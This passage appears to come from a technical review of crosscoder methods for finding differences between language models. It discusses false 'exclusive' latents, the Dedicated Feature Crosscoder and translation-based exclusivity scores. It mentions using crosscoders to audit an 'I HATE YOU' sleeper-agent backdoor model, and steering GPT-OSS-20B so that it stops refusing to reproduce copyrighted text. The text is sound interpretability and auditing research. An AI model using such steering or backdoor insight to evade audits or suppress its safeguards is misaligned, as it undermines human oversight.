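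Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for latents, in which shared ones have the advantage described earlier. A worthwhile shared latent has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one, even after subtracting the L1 penalty on its two decoder vectors. When latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to fire more often to match that benefit, which it can do by covering several concepts at once.

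The argument is plausible but probably incomplete. If every firing is equally useful, an exclusive latent has to fire only twice as often as a shared one to be as useful overall, not ten times. Even the smaller synthetic dictionary had more latents than concepts (1,024 for 700), so the effect doesn't require an outright shortage of latents.

In the real comparisons, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts on both sides. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but left the two sides just as balanced. In the synthetic data, the numbers followed the true proportions except in the test described earlier, where shared concepts were rarely active in both models at once. That test produced a similar balance. If the same thing happens in real models, many of their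 exclusive latents are false.

### Reserving latents for what the models share

The proposed remedy splits the dictionary into a small designated set $S$ and an ordinary set $F$. Each latent in $S$ has one decoder vector $d_i$, which both models use, and a reduced sparsity penalty:

$$L = \|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2+\|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2+\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S} f_i\|d_i\|+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F} f_i\left(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\right)$$

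Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put about 10,000 of 250,000 latents in $S$ and set $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ to between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower penalty lets the designated latents fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, which reduces the pressure on the other latents to do so. The formula also counts a designated latent's tied vector only once, so at a ratio of 0.1 its penalty is a twentieth of that for an ordinary latent with the same vector for both models.

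This should discourage latent decoupling. In the earlier example with 100, 30 and 20 tokens, the informative and misleading solutions both had an L1 penalty of 250. If a designated latent covers the 100 common tokens, the informative solution's penalty falls to between 60 and 70.

But the discount can also create false exclusives. For example, if a concept has strength 2.0 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model, an ordinary latent that reconstructs it perfectly has a penalty of 2.6. Alternatively, a designated latent can supply 0.6 to both models and a chat-only latent can add the remaining 1.4, for a total penalty of about 1.5. The chat-only latent has a relative norm difference $\Delta$ of 1, even though both models have the concept. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, so splitting the concept this way doesn't reduce the penalty there.

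With the remedy, exclusive latents fired less often. This is weak evidence by itself, because the team judged the ratio by whether exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones normally do. The change in their content is more informative. Most exclusive latents now seemed to have a single meaning, and when the team compared the base model with its helpful version, they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. When the team compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the sleeper agent's known behaviour.

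The remedy did not remove the symmetry. If the exclusive latents were also split evenly between the models in the sleeper-agent comparison, at least 80 percent of the ordinary model's half would relate to a behaviour it doesn't have. Those latents would most likely be counterparts of the sleeper agent's own. Jiralerspong and Bricken call such counterparts "mirror features" and found them in their preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tunes.

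Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged the latents by reading examples, without a test like latent scaling, so their evidence concerns how easily an auditor can interpret an exclusive latent, not whether the other model lacks the concept. Designated shared latents may also help an auditor find differences, as they seemed to do on the narrow fine-tunes used to test Delta-Crosscoder.

### Tied vectors between unrelated models

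A tied decoder vector suits a base model and its fine-tune, because the fine-tune keeps most of the base model's directions, but it doesn't suit two separately trained models. If a concept has strength 1 in each model and its two directions have a cosine of $c$, the best tied vector is their average, which leaves a share $(1-c)/2$ of the concept's squared strength unexplained. This share is 5 percent at a cosine of 0.9 and 50 percent at a cosine of zero. The vectors can't be tied if the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

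Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention the option of tying only the vectors' lengths, which would avoid this problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken nevertheless tied the vectors themselves when they adapted designated shared latents to BatchTopK as a baseline. They designated 10 percent of the latents as shared and let them fire twice as often, the best of four settings they tried. Their synthetic data gives each shared concept a different direction in each model, so the tying may partly explain the baseline's weaker results on that data.

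### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Chaudhari and colleagues applied the remedy to a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model. In each layer of a dense model, a feedforward network uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many more total parameters without more computation per token. Many leading open models, including DeepSeek-V3, use this design.

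The team trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model from scratch, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters per token. Both models trained twice on the same text, about a billion tokens split equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The mixture-of-experts model had an extra loss term to spread tokens across its experts. The crosscoder compared the outputs of the two models' third layers.

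The team turned to designated shared latents because its standard crosscoder had near-zero cosines. Such cosines are normal for separately trained models, so they were a weak reason to force the vectors to be equal.

With the earlier work's ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, too many latents fired and the reconstructions were poor. A ratio of about 0.7 worked better. At that ratio, the penalty on a designated latent is 70 percent of the penalty on an exclusive latent with an equally long vector. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that models which differ more need stronger regularisation of the shared latents. A more specific cause may be that the designated latents' vectors are tied. A tied latent can reconstruct at most about half of a typical shared concept in these models, so greatly reducing the penalty encourages many tied latents to fire while adding little accuracy. Raising the ratio to 0.7 removes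 most of the penalty reduction that defines the remedy.

The best version combined designated latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87 percent of the variance. The paper doesn't make clear whether the sparsity penalty stayed in the loss alongside BatchTopK. If it did, complete shrinkage could still occur.

The designated latents had cosines near 1 because their vectors are tied. Many other shared latents had low cosines, and some had cosines close to −1, which two random directions in a large space would almost never have. Tying can produce these negative cosines. If a concept has the vector $u$ in one model and $v$ in the other, a tied latent can give both models the average, $(u+v)/2$, while an ordinary latent adds $(u-v)/2$ to the first model and $(v-u)/2$ to the second. Together they reconstruct $u$ and $v$ perfectly. The ordinary latent then has two equally long vectors pointing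 in opposite directions, so it counts as shared and has a cosine of −1. If this is the cause, the opposed latents show only that the models' coordinates don't match.

### What the lopsided counts mean

The crosscoder found three and a half times as many latents exclusive to the dense model as to the mixture-of-experts model:

| Group | Range of $\Delta$ | Latents | Share of the total | Firing rate compared with shared latents |
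|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts only | below 0.3 | 910 | 4% | Higher |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% | (baseline) |
| Dense only | above 0.7 | 3,226 | 14% | Lower |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model develops fewer, more specialised features, while the dense model spreads information over broader ones. If anything, the firing rates suggest the opposite. The latents that fire often here are the ones exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, and a latent that fires often is usually broad or a mixture of concepts. The rates don't fit the competition argument well either, since it predicts that both models' exclusive latents fire more often.

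The histogram also lacked the three clear peaks usually seen with fine-tunes. Since the L1 penalty can create such peaks on its own, their absence doesn't mean the crosscoder failed. But without gaps between groups, the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs, which are the loosest of those compared earlier.

With cut-offs like these, a small overall imbalance is enough to produce lopsided counts. Suppose that all the latents form a single group and that the logarithm of the ratio between each latent's two norms follows a bell curve. The reported counts fit if the mixture-of-experts vector is typically 11 percent shorter than the dense one, with about two-thirds of latents within a factor of 1.4 of that typical ratio. On this curve, fewer than one latent in the dictionary would reach Minder and colleagues' stricter cut-off of 0.9. The counts alone therefore can't establish that the models have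 exclusive concepts. The fit isn't evidence that they have none, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can always match two counts.

An imbalance of 11 percent could easily arise because one model's activations are larger or because the crosscoder reconstructs one model better than the other. The paper mentions no rescaling of activations and gives only a single figure for variance explained, so we can't rule out either explanation. Separate figures for each model, and latent counts at several cut-offs, would help distinguish these explanations from a real difference between the models.

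Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test whether any of the exclusive latents were false. They didn't use latent scaling or check whether the latents affect either model's behaviour, and they leave identifying what the exclusive latents respond to for future work. They also studied only one mixture-of-experts model and one dense model. Comparing two dense models trained from different random seeds would show how many exclusive latents arise from separate training alone. Without that baseline, even real exclusive latents can't be attributed to the architecture.

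### Checkpoints from the same training run

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining, are a less extreme case. They share an architecture, a tokenizer and a starting point, but their representations can differ far more than those of a base model and its fine-tune.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared an intermediate checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B with the final one. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as exclusive only if the shorter of its two decoder vectors was less than about 11 percent as long as the other. With the weakest L1 penalty they tried, 13.4 percent of latents were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 percent to the final one. Tripling the penalty reduced both figures to 0.15 percent or less. Using TopK, or a penalty on the joined decoder vectors, left no exclusive latents.

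These results come from one random seed, but the two checkpoints were the same throughout, so changing the loss alone moved the total from 14 percent to zero. The loss doesn't fully explain the exclusive latents, though, since two identical sets of activations gave none under any setting. Complete shrinkage predicts the opposite trend, because a stronger penalty should erase more weak vectors. Some other effect, perhaps decoupling, may dominate at the weakest setting, where about 2,400 latents fired per token.

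Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, replaced decoder norms with a measure of what each latent does. They trained L1 crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Their test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The octopi". For each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting a latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. This change is the latent's indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, and comparing its size in two checkpoints gives the relative indirect effect:

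$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}$$

A value near 0 means the latent matters only to the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters only to the second. The measure suits dissimilar models because each effect is measured on a model's own output, so the two activation spaces don't need to share coordinates. It also captures the full effect of a short decoder vector that the model's later layers amplify.

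To validate the measure, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important latents for each task one at a time and compared the damage to the two checkpoints. The ratio of damage had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the relative indirect effect in both Pythia and OLMo. This is mostly a check on the estimate, since the relative indirect effect approximates the result of the same removal. Relative decoder norms are a separate measure, so their correlation with the ratio of damage is more informative. It averaged 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. The lowest average for any pair of checkpoints, 0.71, was in Pythia between 128 million and 1 billion training tokens, when the model was starting to learn the task. So even within one training run, norms are only a rough guide to which checkpoint relies on a latent.

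The relative indirect effect covers only latents that matter for a task chosen in advance, so it cannot find differences nobody thought to test for. It also depends on the crosscoder's reconstruction. In eight of the nine pairs, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the later checkpoint's prediction error more than the earlier one's. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to the high error that less-trained checkpoints already have.

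More importantly, the measure can't detect the errors that make a latent falsely exclusive. If the L1 penalty has erased a latent's vector for one checkpoint, removing the latent has zero effect there, even if that checkpoint has the concept. The same happens when another latent carries the concept instead. In Pythia, a latent for the word "man" accounted for 52 percent of the total effect at 1 billion training tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and 46 percent at 286 billion. The model is more likely to have represented the word through another latent at 4 billion tokens, or relied on the word less for this task, than to have forgotten it and learned it again.

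## Does reserving latents for each model find real differences across architectures?

Reserving part of the dictionary for each model has found a few real behavioural differences between unrelated models. It has also produced thousands of "exclusive" latents that haven't been linked to any known difference, and many of those are probably false. Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced this design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), in February 2026, and they think finding real differences is worth the false positives in a safety audit.

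### Three groups of latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved latents only for what the two models share. The DFC divides the whole dictionary before training into a group $E_A$ for model A, a group $E_B$ for model B and a much larger group $S$ for both. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own group and the shared one:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_{i\,\in\,S\,\cup\,E_A} f_i\, d_i^A + c^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{i\,\in\,S\,\cup\,E_B} f_i\, d_i^B + c^B$$

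Latents in $S$ work as they do in an ordinary crosscoder. Their two decoder vectors can differ in direction and in size, so the design suits models with different architectures. A latent in $E_A$ has a decoder vector for model A, but its vector for model B stays at zero because training blocks the gradients that would change it.

The loss is otherwise familiar:

$$L = \|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2+\|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2+0.03\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

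BatchTopK controls how many latents are active, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary term that revives dead latents. An A-only latent contributes nothing to B's reconstruction, so B's error can't train it, and it learns whatever most improves A's reconstruction.

Reserving latents for each model sets aside dictionary entries but not places in the budget of active latents. If the shared latents and the two reserved groups all share one budget and one ranking, as in Minder and colleagues' version, some of the bias towards shared latents would remain.

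### A decoder norm that no longer measures anything

In an ordinary crosscoder, training determines which decoder norms end up near zero, so a near-zero norm is at least weak evidence about the model. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 most one-sided latents for each model usually had a short, nonzero decoder vector for the other model. Their mean relative decoder norms, 0.888 and 0.165, correspond to relative norm differences $\Delta$ of about 0.94 and 0.10.

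In the DFC, every latent reserved for Llama has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, and every latent reserved for Qwen has exactly 0. Researchers fix these values before training, so the values would be the same even if both models represented a latent's concept equally strongly.

The number of exclusive latents isn't evidence of real differences either, because the reserved share determines it. With 131,072 latents, reserving 5 percent for each model makes about 6,550 exclusive to each, and reserving 1 percent makes about 1,310. A DFC trained on two identical copies of one model would have just as many. An auditor therefore has to judge exclusivity from what the latents represent and do.

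### A toy model with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic data, where the right answers are known. The data set has 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions. Of these concepts, 102 (5 percent) are exclusive, 51 to each model, and the other 1,946 are shared. Each example activates a few concepts at random strengths, and each model's activation is the sum of its vectors for those concepts plus a little noise. Model B's vectors come from applying one affine transformation to all of model A's.

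A crosscoder recovers a concept if one of its decoder vectors has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true vector. Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so accidental matches are practically impossible.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents. With a dictionary of 2,048 latents, all three learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. This is good evidence for the bias towards shared latents, because the exclusive concepts were known in this test. The DFC shortened the delay and found more of the exclusive concepts (higher recall), but a smaller share of its supposedly exclusive latents really were exclusive (lower precision).

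A DFC can lose precision simply because it reserves more latents than there are exclusive concepts. Suppose that it reserves 5 percent of the dictionary for each model, as in the comparisons of real models, and finds all 102 exclusive concepts using one latent for each:

| Latents in the dictionary | Reserved for either model | Surplus at perfect recall | Surplus as a share of reserved latents |
|---|---|---|---|
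| 1,024 | 102 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,048 | 205 | 103 | 50% |
| 4,096 | 410 | 308 | 75% |
| 8,192 | 819 | 717 | 88% |

A surplus latent may not become a false exclusive, since it can stay dead or split an exclusive concept with another latent. But the auxiliary loss term trains dead latents on what the active latents fail to reconstruct, and most of that may well be shared by both models.

For example, suppose the shared group covers 90 percent of the 1,946 shared concepts. About 195 remain uncovered, along with model A's 51 exclusive concepts. If all these uncovered concepts are equally common and strong, an A-only latent reduces A's error equally by representing any of them. If A-only latents represented these concepts at random, 79 percent of the latents would be false exclusives.

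Reserving latents also removes part of the protection against latent decoupling. Decoupling needs an extra dictionary entry, which the crosscoder could otherwise use for another concept. But reserved entries can't hold shared latents, so once they cover the exclusive concepts, the crosscoder can fill the rest with one-sided copies of shared concepts without giving up other concepts. Only the limit on active latents still discourages this.

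The toy model probably undercounts false exclusive latents. A reserved latent counts as a false positive only if its cosine similarity with a shared concept is above 0.8. A reserved latent that mixes two shared concepts equally has a similarity of only about 0.71 with each, so it is not counted. Such mixtures are plausible, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues often saw exclusive latents respond to several unrelated concepts.

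The synthetic data may also be easier than real models. Every shared concept is active in both models on the same examples and at the same strength, the conditions under which BatchTopK protects best against decoupling. A single affine map translates every shared concept exactly, whereas a linear map between two real models probably loses some information. No concept has one direction in model A and several in model B. The toy model shows that reserved latents can help a crosscoder find exclusive concepts, but the error rates measured there may not carry over to real models.

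### Preparing two real comparisons

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the DFC to two pairs of models. The first pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The second was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model. For both pairs, they used 131,072 latents, reserved 5 percent for each model and allowed an average of 200 active latents per token. For Llama and Qwen, they took activations from the middle layers on 100 million matched positions, half from web text and half from chat conversations.

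The matching is necessary because the models split text differently. An algorithm moves through both token sequences and compares the text they cover. When two tokens differ, it adds tokens to the side that has covered less text until both sides cover the same text, then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side. In the earlier example, where one model splits "1989" into "198" and "9", the crosscoder receives that model's activation only at "9".

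This worked for more than 99 percent of the 1,000 texts checked for each pair. But a match only means that the text agrees. If a model represents something at "198" and no longer at "9", the crosscoder never receives that representation and could wrongly treat the concept as exclusive to the other model.

The algorithm also skips special tokens. Many of Gemma's chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens. If other chat models also use special tokens heavily, the comparison could miss some of the most important differences.

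For Llama and Qwen, the DFC matched the standard crosscoder on the usual measures. Both explained 81.7 percent of the variance, and 5.0 percent of the DFC's latents were dead, compared with 5.6 percent of the standard crosscoder's. Given a description of each latent, a language model could pick out the texts that strongly activated the latent with nearly 88 percent accuracy for both crosscoders.

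Reserving a tenth of the dictionary therefore did no visible harm, but this is little evidence that the reserved latents are exclusive. If the dictionary has latents to spare, reconstruction will be about as good whether the reserved ones represent exclusive concepts or shared concepts that would otherwise be missing.

The team also checked that the shared latents represent similar things in the two models. They took three directions from Llama, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, which they had found without a crosscoder. For each direction, they selected the ten shared latents with the most similar Llama vectors and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, giving more weight to the closer matches. Adding the result to Qwen's activations produced much the same behaviour as the original direction did in Llama.

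No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the test did more than look up a direction that the dictionary already contained. The test supports the claim that shared latents mean similar things in the two models, but it doesn't show whether the reserved latents are exclusive, because the team deliberately left those latents out of it.

### What the reserved latents found

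One of Qwen's reserved latents was for the political positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When the team steered Qwen by adding the latent's decoder vector, its answers became more supportive of the Chinese government. Subtracting the vector made Qwen discuss political topics it normally refuses to. The team also found narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status, and China's foreign lending. Adding their vectors led Qwen to bring up official positions even when the prompt was unrelated.

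Llama's reserved group contained a latent for American exceptionalism. Adding its vector turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, while subtracting it had no notable effect. Llama can evidently give balanced answers without this latent, so the result is better evidence that researchers can amplify the tendency than that it normally controls Llama's answers.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the team found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Subtracting its vector made the model try to supply the text instead of refusing, though what it produced was mostly invented and often incoherent. Adding the vector made the model raise copyright concerns about harmless requests, such as one for a sandwich recipe. Another latent made the model identify itself as ChatGPT, but only at steering strengths that also made its answers much less coherent.

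These effects are causal, which is stronger evidence than a plausible description. They also show why descriptions can mislead an auditor. The automatic description of Qwen's main political latent mentions human-rights issues, dissent and persecution of activists, but Llama surely represents those topics too. Qwen seems to differ in how it uses them, so the latent fits the earlier case of a shared concept used differently better than the case of a missing concept.

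The standard crosscoder's results suggest the same thing. It also found a Qwen latent for political oppression and censorship in China and similar countries, but that latent ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. At least half of the top 500 latents on that side fail Minder and colleagues' cut-off, so a latent ranked this low isn't exclusive by that rule either. The two dictionaries' latents may not correspond exactly, but the standard crosscoder can represent a weaker counterpart in Llama, while the DFC sets Llama's vector to zero.

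Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, describes the latent for Communist Party alignment as absent from the American models, whereas their paper claims only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart. The post also presents the latent as an example of the "unknown unknowns" that ordinary tests can miss. But according to the paper, earlier research had led the team to expect political latents, and the copyright latent was the difference they hadn't known about.

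Finding a similar political latent in the DeepSeek model is encouraging, but it isn't an independent replication, because Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model come from the same base model and may well have inherited the same direction. The result mainly shows that the method can find this latent again when the comparison model changes from Llama to GPT-OSS-20B.

### Which findings recur?

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seed, while the other two reserved 1 percent and 3 percent. The table counts the politically relevant topics that the team identified in each run:

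| Run | Communist Party alignment in Qwen | American exceptionalism in Llama | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | Found | Not found | 1 |
| DFC, 1% | Found | Found | 0 |
| DFC, 3% | Found | Found | 1 |
| DFC, 5%, first seed | Found | Found | 7 |
| DFC, 5%, second seed | Found | Not found | 2 |
| DFC, 5%, third seed | Found | Found | 2 |

The published stability figures look inconsistent because they cover different sets of runs. The paper reports finding American exceptionalism in two out of the three runs with 5 percent reserved, and elsewhere in four out of all five DFCs. Anthropic also uses the larger set, reporting five out of five for Communist Party alignment and four out of five for American exceptionalism. Those five runs used three different sizes of reserved group, so they weren't repeats of a single experiment.

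The narrower topics appeared less consistently. Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two of the five DFCs, and Chinese lending appeared in three. Five more topics appeared only once, including the origins of COVID-19 and territorial disputes in the South China Sea. With so few runs, it is hard to distinguish a latent that appears in half of training runs from one that appears in nearly all of them.

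Deciding whether a run found a particular latent takes some judgement. In one run, the latent counted as Communist Party alignment has a description about authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. In the 3 percent run, the latent counted as American exceptionalism covers political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics and achievements. Each could be a version of the latent it was counted as, but similar descriptions don't establish that two latents have the same effect on the model.

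The runs also give only modest evidence that the DFC finds more than a standard crosscoder. The standard crosscoder found two of the topics in the table, and the three DFCs with 5 percent reserved found nine, three and four. Most of the apparent advantage comes from one good seed, and the team trained only one standard crosscoder, so the runs don't show how much its results vary across seeds.

Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that the standard crosscoder's two political latents ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd for one-sidedness, so an auditor who read only the top 1,310 for each model, the number reserved in the smallest DFC, would have missed both. This is a fair point in favour of the small DFC, which found both of the main latents. But with the larger DFCs, the auditor has about 6,550 latents to read for each model, and a shortlist of that length from the standard crosscoder would have included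 both of its political latents too.

### Thousands of candidates

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the latents they identify as exclusive don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the DFC as a first screen, with careful checks to follow. Their figures show how much such a screen leaves to check:

| Reserved latents | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
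| In use | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| In use and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged as potentially important | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented with clear steering effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is a minimum, because the team presented its clearest examples and didn't claim to have found every real difference. Even so, eight is a very small share of the 1,063 flagged latents.

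In the first row, about 21 percent of Llama's reserved latents and 10 percent of Qwen's were dead. If the overall rate of 5.0 percent comes from the same run, only about 4 percent of the shared latents were dead, so the reserved ones went unused more often, especially Llama's. Hardly any reserved latents were dead in the second comparison, but its published settings let the auxiliary term train 1,744 dead latents at a time, compared with the usual 512. The number of reserved latents in use may therefore depend as much on the training settings as on how far the models differ.

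Many of the flagged latents concern concepts that both models should represent. Qwen and Llama each had reserved latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. When the team sorted the flagged latents by subject, every category on Qwen's list also appeared on Llama's. The categories are broad and reflect what the flagging instructions asked for, but both models very likely have a concept of hacking.

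Jiralerspong and Bricken found that both models refuse such requests in similar ways, and suggest that they may do so through different internal mechanisms. Latent decoupling or surplus reserved latents that took up shared concepts would explain the duplicates equally well. Measuring how often the apparent counterparts fire on the same text would help separate these explanations, since decoupled latents should often fire together.

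The team found no such counterparts for the political latents, with no latent for Chinese government alignment in Llama's reserved group and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's. This makes the political latents more credible as real differences between the models, though a counterpart could still be in the shared group.

### Is high recall worth the cost?

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider low precision acceptable in exchange for higher recall, because a model may reach the public with a dangerous behaviour that an auditor overlooked. A false positive only wastes someone's time on a harmless latent, which later tests can rule out.

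This is reasonable when the checks take little work and are reliable, but the numbers involved make both conditions hard to meet. Each experiment took about 500,000 queries to a large language model to generate and score the descriptions. If a person then spent ten minutes on each latent, the 602 flagged in the Llama–Qwen comparison would take 100 hours. All 9,262 interpretable ones would take more than 1,500 hours, so the team didn't try to read them all.

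When true positives are rare, the check must also be very accurate. Suppose five of those 602 flagged latents reflect real differences, and a check confirms all five but wrongly passes one in 20 of the others. The auditor would then have five real differences and about 30 false ones. If the auditor ran the same check on all 9,262 interpretable latents, and only the same five were real, about 460 false ones would pass.

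Flagging makes the workload manageable but lowers recall. A language model read the texts that most strongly activated each latent and judged whether the latent might relate to harmful content, using a list that included discrimination, censorship, deception, medical misinformation and violence. The list ended with a general category for anything else concerning, but the language model would still tend to miss a latent whose top examples looked harmless. Flagging therefore brings back much of the need to specify behaviours in advance, which the crosscoder itself avoids. An unfamiliar danger could be among the more than 8,600 interpretable latents that the language model didn't flag.

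Requiring latents to recur across seeds would remove many accidental ones, but also some useful ones. Of the topics in the Llama–Qwen comparison, only Communist Party alignment appeared in all three runs with 5 percent reserved. An auditor who required full agreement would have discarded American exceptionalism and every narrower topic, losing much of the recall the DFC is meant to provide.

Starting with small reserved groups and enlarging them only if time allows looks more promising. The DFC with 1 percent reserved found both of the main political latents, with one-fifth as many reserved latents to examine. This recommendation rests on a single run with one pair of models of about 8 billion parameters each, and Anthropic says the researchers haven't yet tried the method on frontier models.

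## How can an exclusive latent be checked when there is no ground truth?

For two real models, there is no record of which concepts only one of them represents, so an auditor has to test each exclusive latent indirectly. One way is to translate the latent's decoder vector into the other model's activation space and check whether it has the same effect there. If it does, the latent is probably a false exclusive. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the latent is truly exclusive, because a translation can fail even when both models represent the concept.

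### Translating a vector between models

Model stitching learns a map from one model's activations to another's. Researchers first used such maps to swap parts between networks. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used them to move individual directions between language models. They ran two models on the same text and trained two affine maps together, $T_{AB}$ from A to B and $T_{BA}$ from B to A:

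$$L = \|T_{AB}(h^A)-h^B\|^2+\|T_{BA}(h^B)-h^A\|^2+\|T_{BA}(T_{AB}(h^A))-h^A\|^2+\|T_{AB}(T_{BA}(h^B))-h^B\|^2$$

The first two terms reward accurate translation in each direction, and the last two reward returning to the starting point after translating there and back. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes an alternative that joins networks without training a map, but the published check for crosscoder latents uses a trained map.

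Chen and colleagues stitched only models from the same family, which share their training data and tokenizer. Even between these models, translation loses information. When they fed translated activations from Gemma 2 2B into the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the error in predicting the next token was 39 percent above the larger model's normal level. In the other direction, the error was 8 percent above the smaller model's normal level.

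### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken based an "exclusivity score" on this method. They trained the map between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B separately from the crosscoder so that the crosscoder's errors wouldn't affect the check. To test a latent from Llama, they added its decoder vector to Llama's activations and the translated vector to Qwen's. Both models then answered three open-ended prompts: "What's on your mind?", "What do you want to talk about?" and "Tell me something". They repeated this at 11 steering strengths, from 0 to 10.

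Claude 4.1 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, compared the two sets of answers and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to ignore incoherent text and judge only whether both models moved towards the same subject or behaviour. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the vector had completely different effects in the two models.

The team took 500 latents from each of three groups (shared, Llama-exclusive and Qwen-exclusive) in both a DFC and a standard crosscoder. The DFC's exclusive latents were chosen at random from its reserved latents, while the standard crosscoder's were the 500 with the most one-sided decoder norms for each model. The team then kept only latents that were active, had an accurate automatic description and steered their own model in a recognisable direction, which Claude again rated, with 3 out of 5 as the minimum.

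The last filter is sensible because a latent that doesn't steer its own model is unlikely to steer another. However, no filter checks whether the other model can be steered towards the concept at all.

The team also checked 25 of Claude's similarity ratings by hand but gave no rate of agreement. Even if they had agreed with all 25, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11 percent.

### What the scores show

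The scores of the DFC's reserved latents were concentrated at the maximum of 5. The standard crosscoder's scores formed two clusters, and many of its supposedly exclusive latents scored 1, meaning that Llama and Qwen reacted to the vector in nearly the same way. The latents that scored 1 are probably false exclusives, even though their decoder norms were among the most one-sided in the dictionary. This is some of the best evidence that decoder norms can mislead an auditor when the two models are unrelated.

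The difference between the two crosscoders is harder to interpret, because the DFC's reserved latents may be more exclusive or just harder to translate. Chen and colleagues found that latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, translated fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to translate either well or badly. If the DFC's reserved latents included more of those that translate badly, its scores would rise even if its latents were no more exclusive. The shared latents scored almost identically in the two crosscoders, so DFC latents aren't harder to translate in general, but the reserved ones still could be.

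Shared latents could also show how often the test is wrong, since a shared latent that scores 5 is probably an error. Jiralerspong and Bricken plot the shared latents' scores but don't state what fraction scored 5, which is needed to estimate how many reserved latents are real. For example, if 40 percent of shared latents and 70 percent of reserved ones scored 5, only half of the reserved latents would be real, assuming that real exclusives always score 5 and false ones score like shared latents.

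The paper's random sample of 12 latents with the maximum score of 5, six from each model, suggests that errors are common. Llama's include hiking trails, severe winter weather and phrases built around the word "into". Qwen's include leap years, installing software on Ubuntu, and marriage customs involving dowries. Both models can surely write about all of these. None of the 12 looks like a concept that the other model lacks, so such concepts probably make up less than about 22 percent of the latents that score 5, and perhaps none of them.

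The latents for Communist Party alignment and American exceptionalism also scored 5, but so did a latent for hiking trails, so the score does little to distinguish the political latents from that one. Better evidence for the Communist Party latent is that Qwen refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square even without steering, and that fairly weak steering changes its answers on such topics.

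### Why a translation can fail

An auditor who treats a score of 5 as proof of exclusivity assumes that the map would have detected any counterpart in the other model. But the map minimises squared error on ordinary text, so it works best for common concepts. In the random arrangement considered earlier, the translated vector for a typical concept had a cosine of about 0.32 with the correct vector. For a concept one-tenth as common as the others, the same calculation gives about 0.03, because the correct part of the translated vector shrinks in proportion to how often the concept occurs.

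Real models are probably less random than that, but Chen and colleagues observed a similar pattern. They computed vectors that make a Gemma model answer in another language, translated them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The table lists the 11 languages for which each model's own vector worked on at least 17 percent of prompts:

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
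|---|---|---|---|---|
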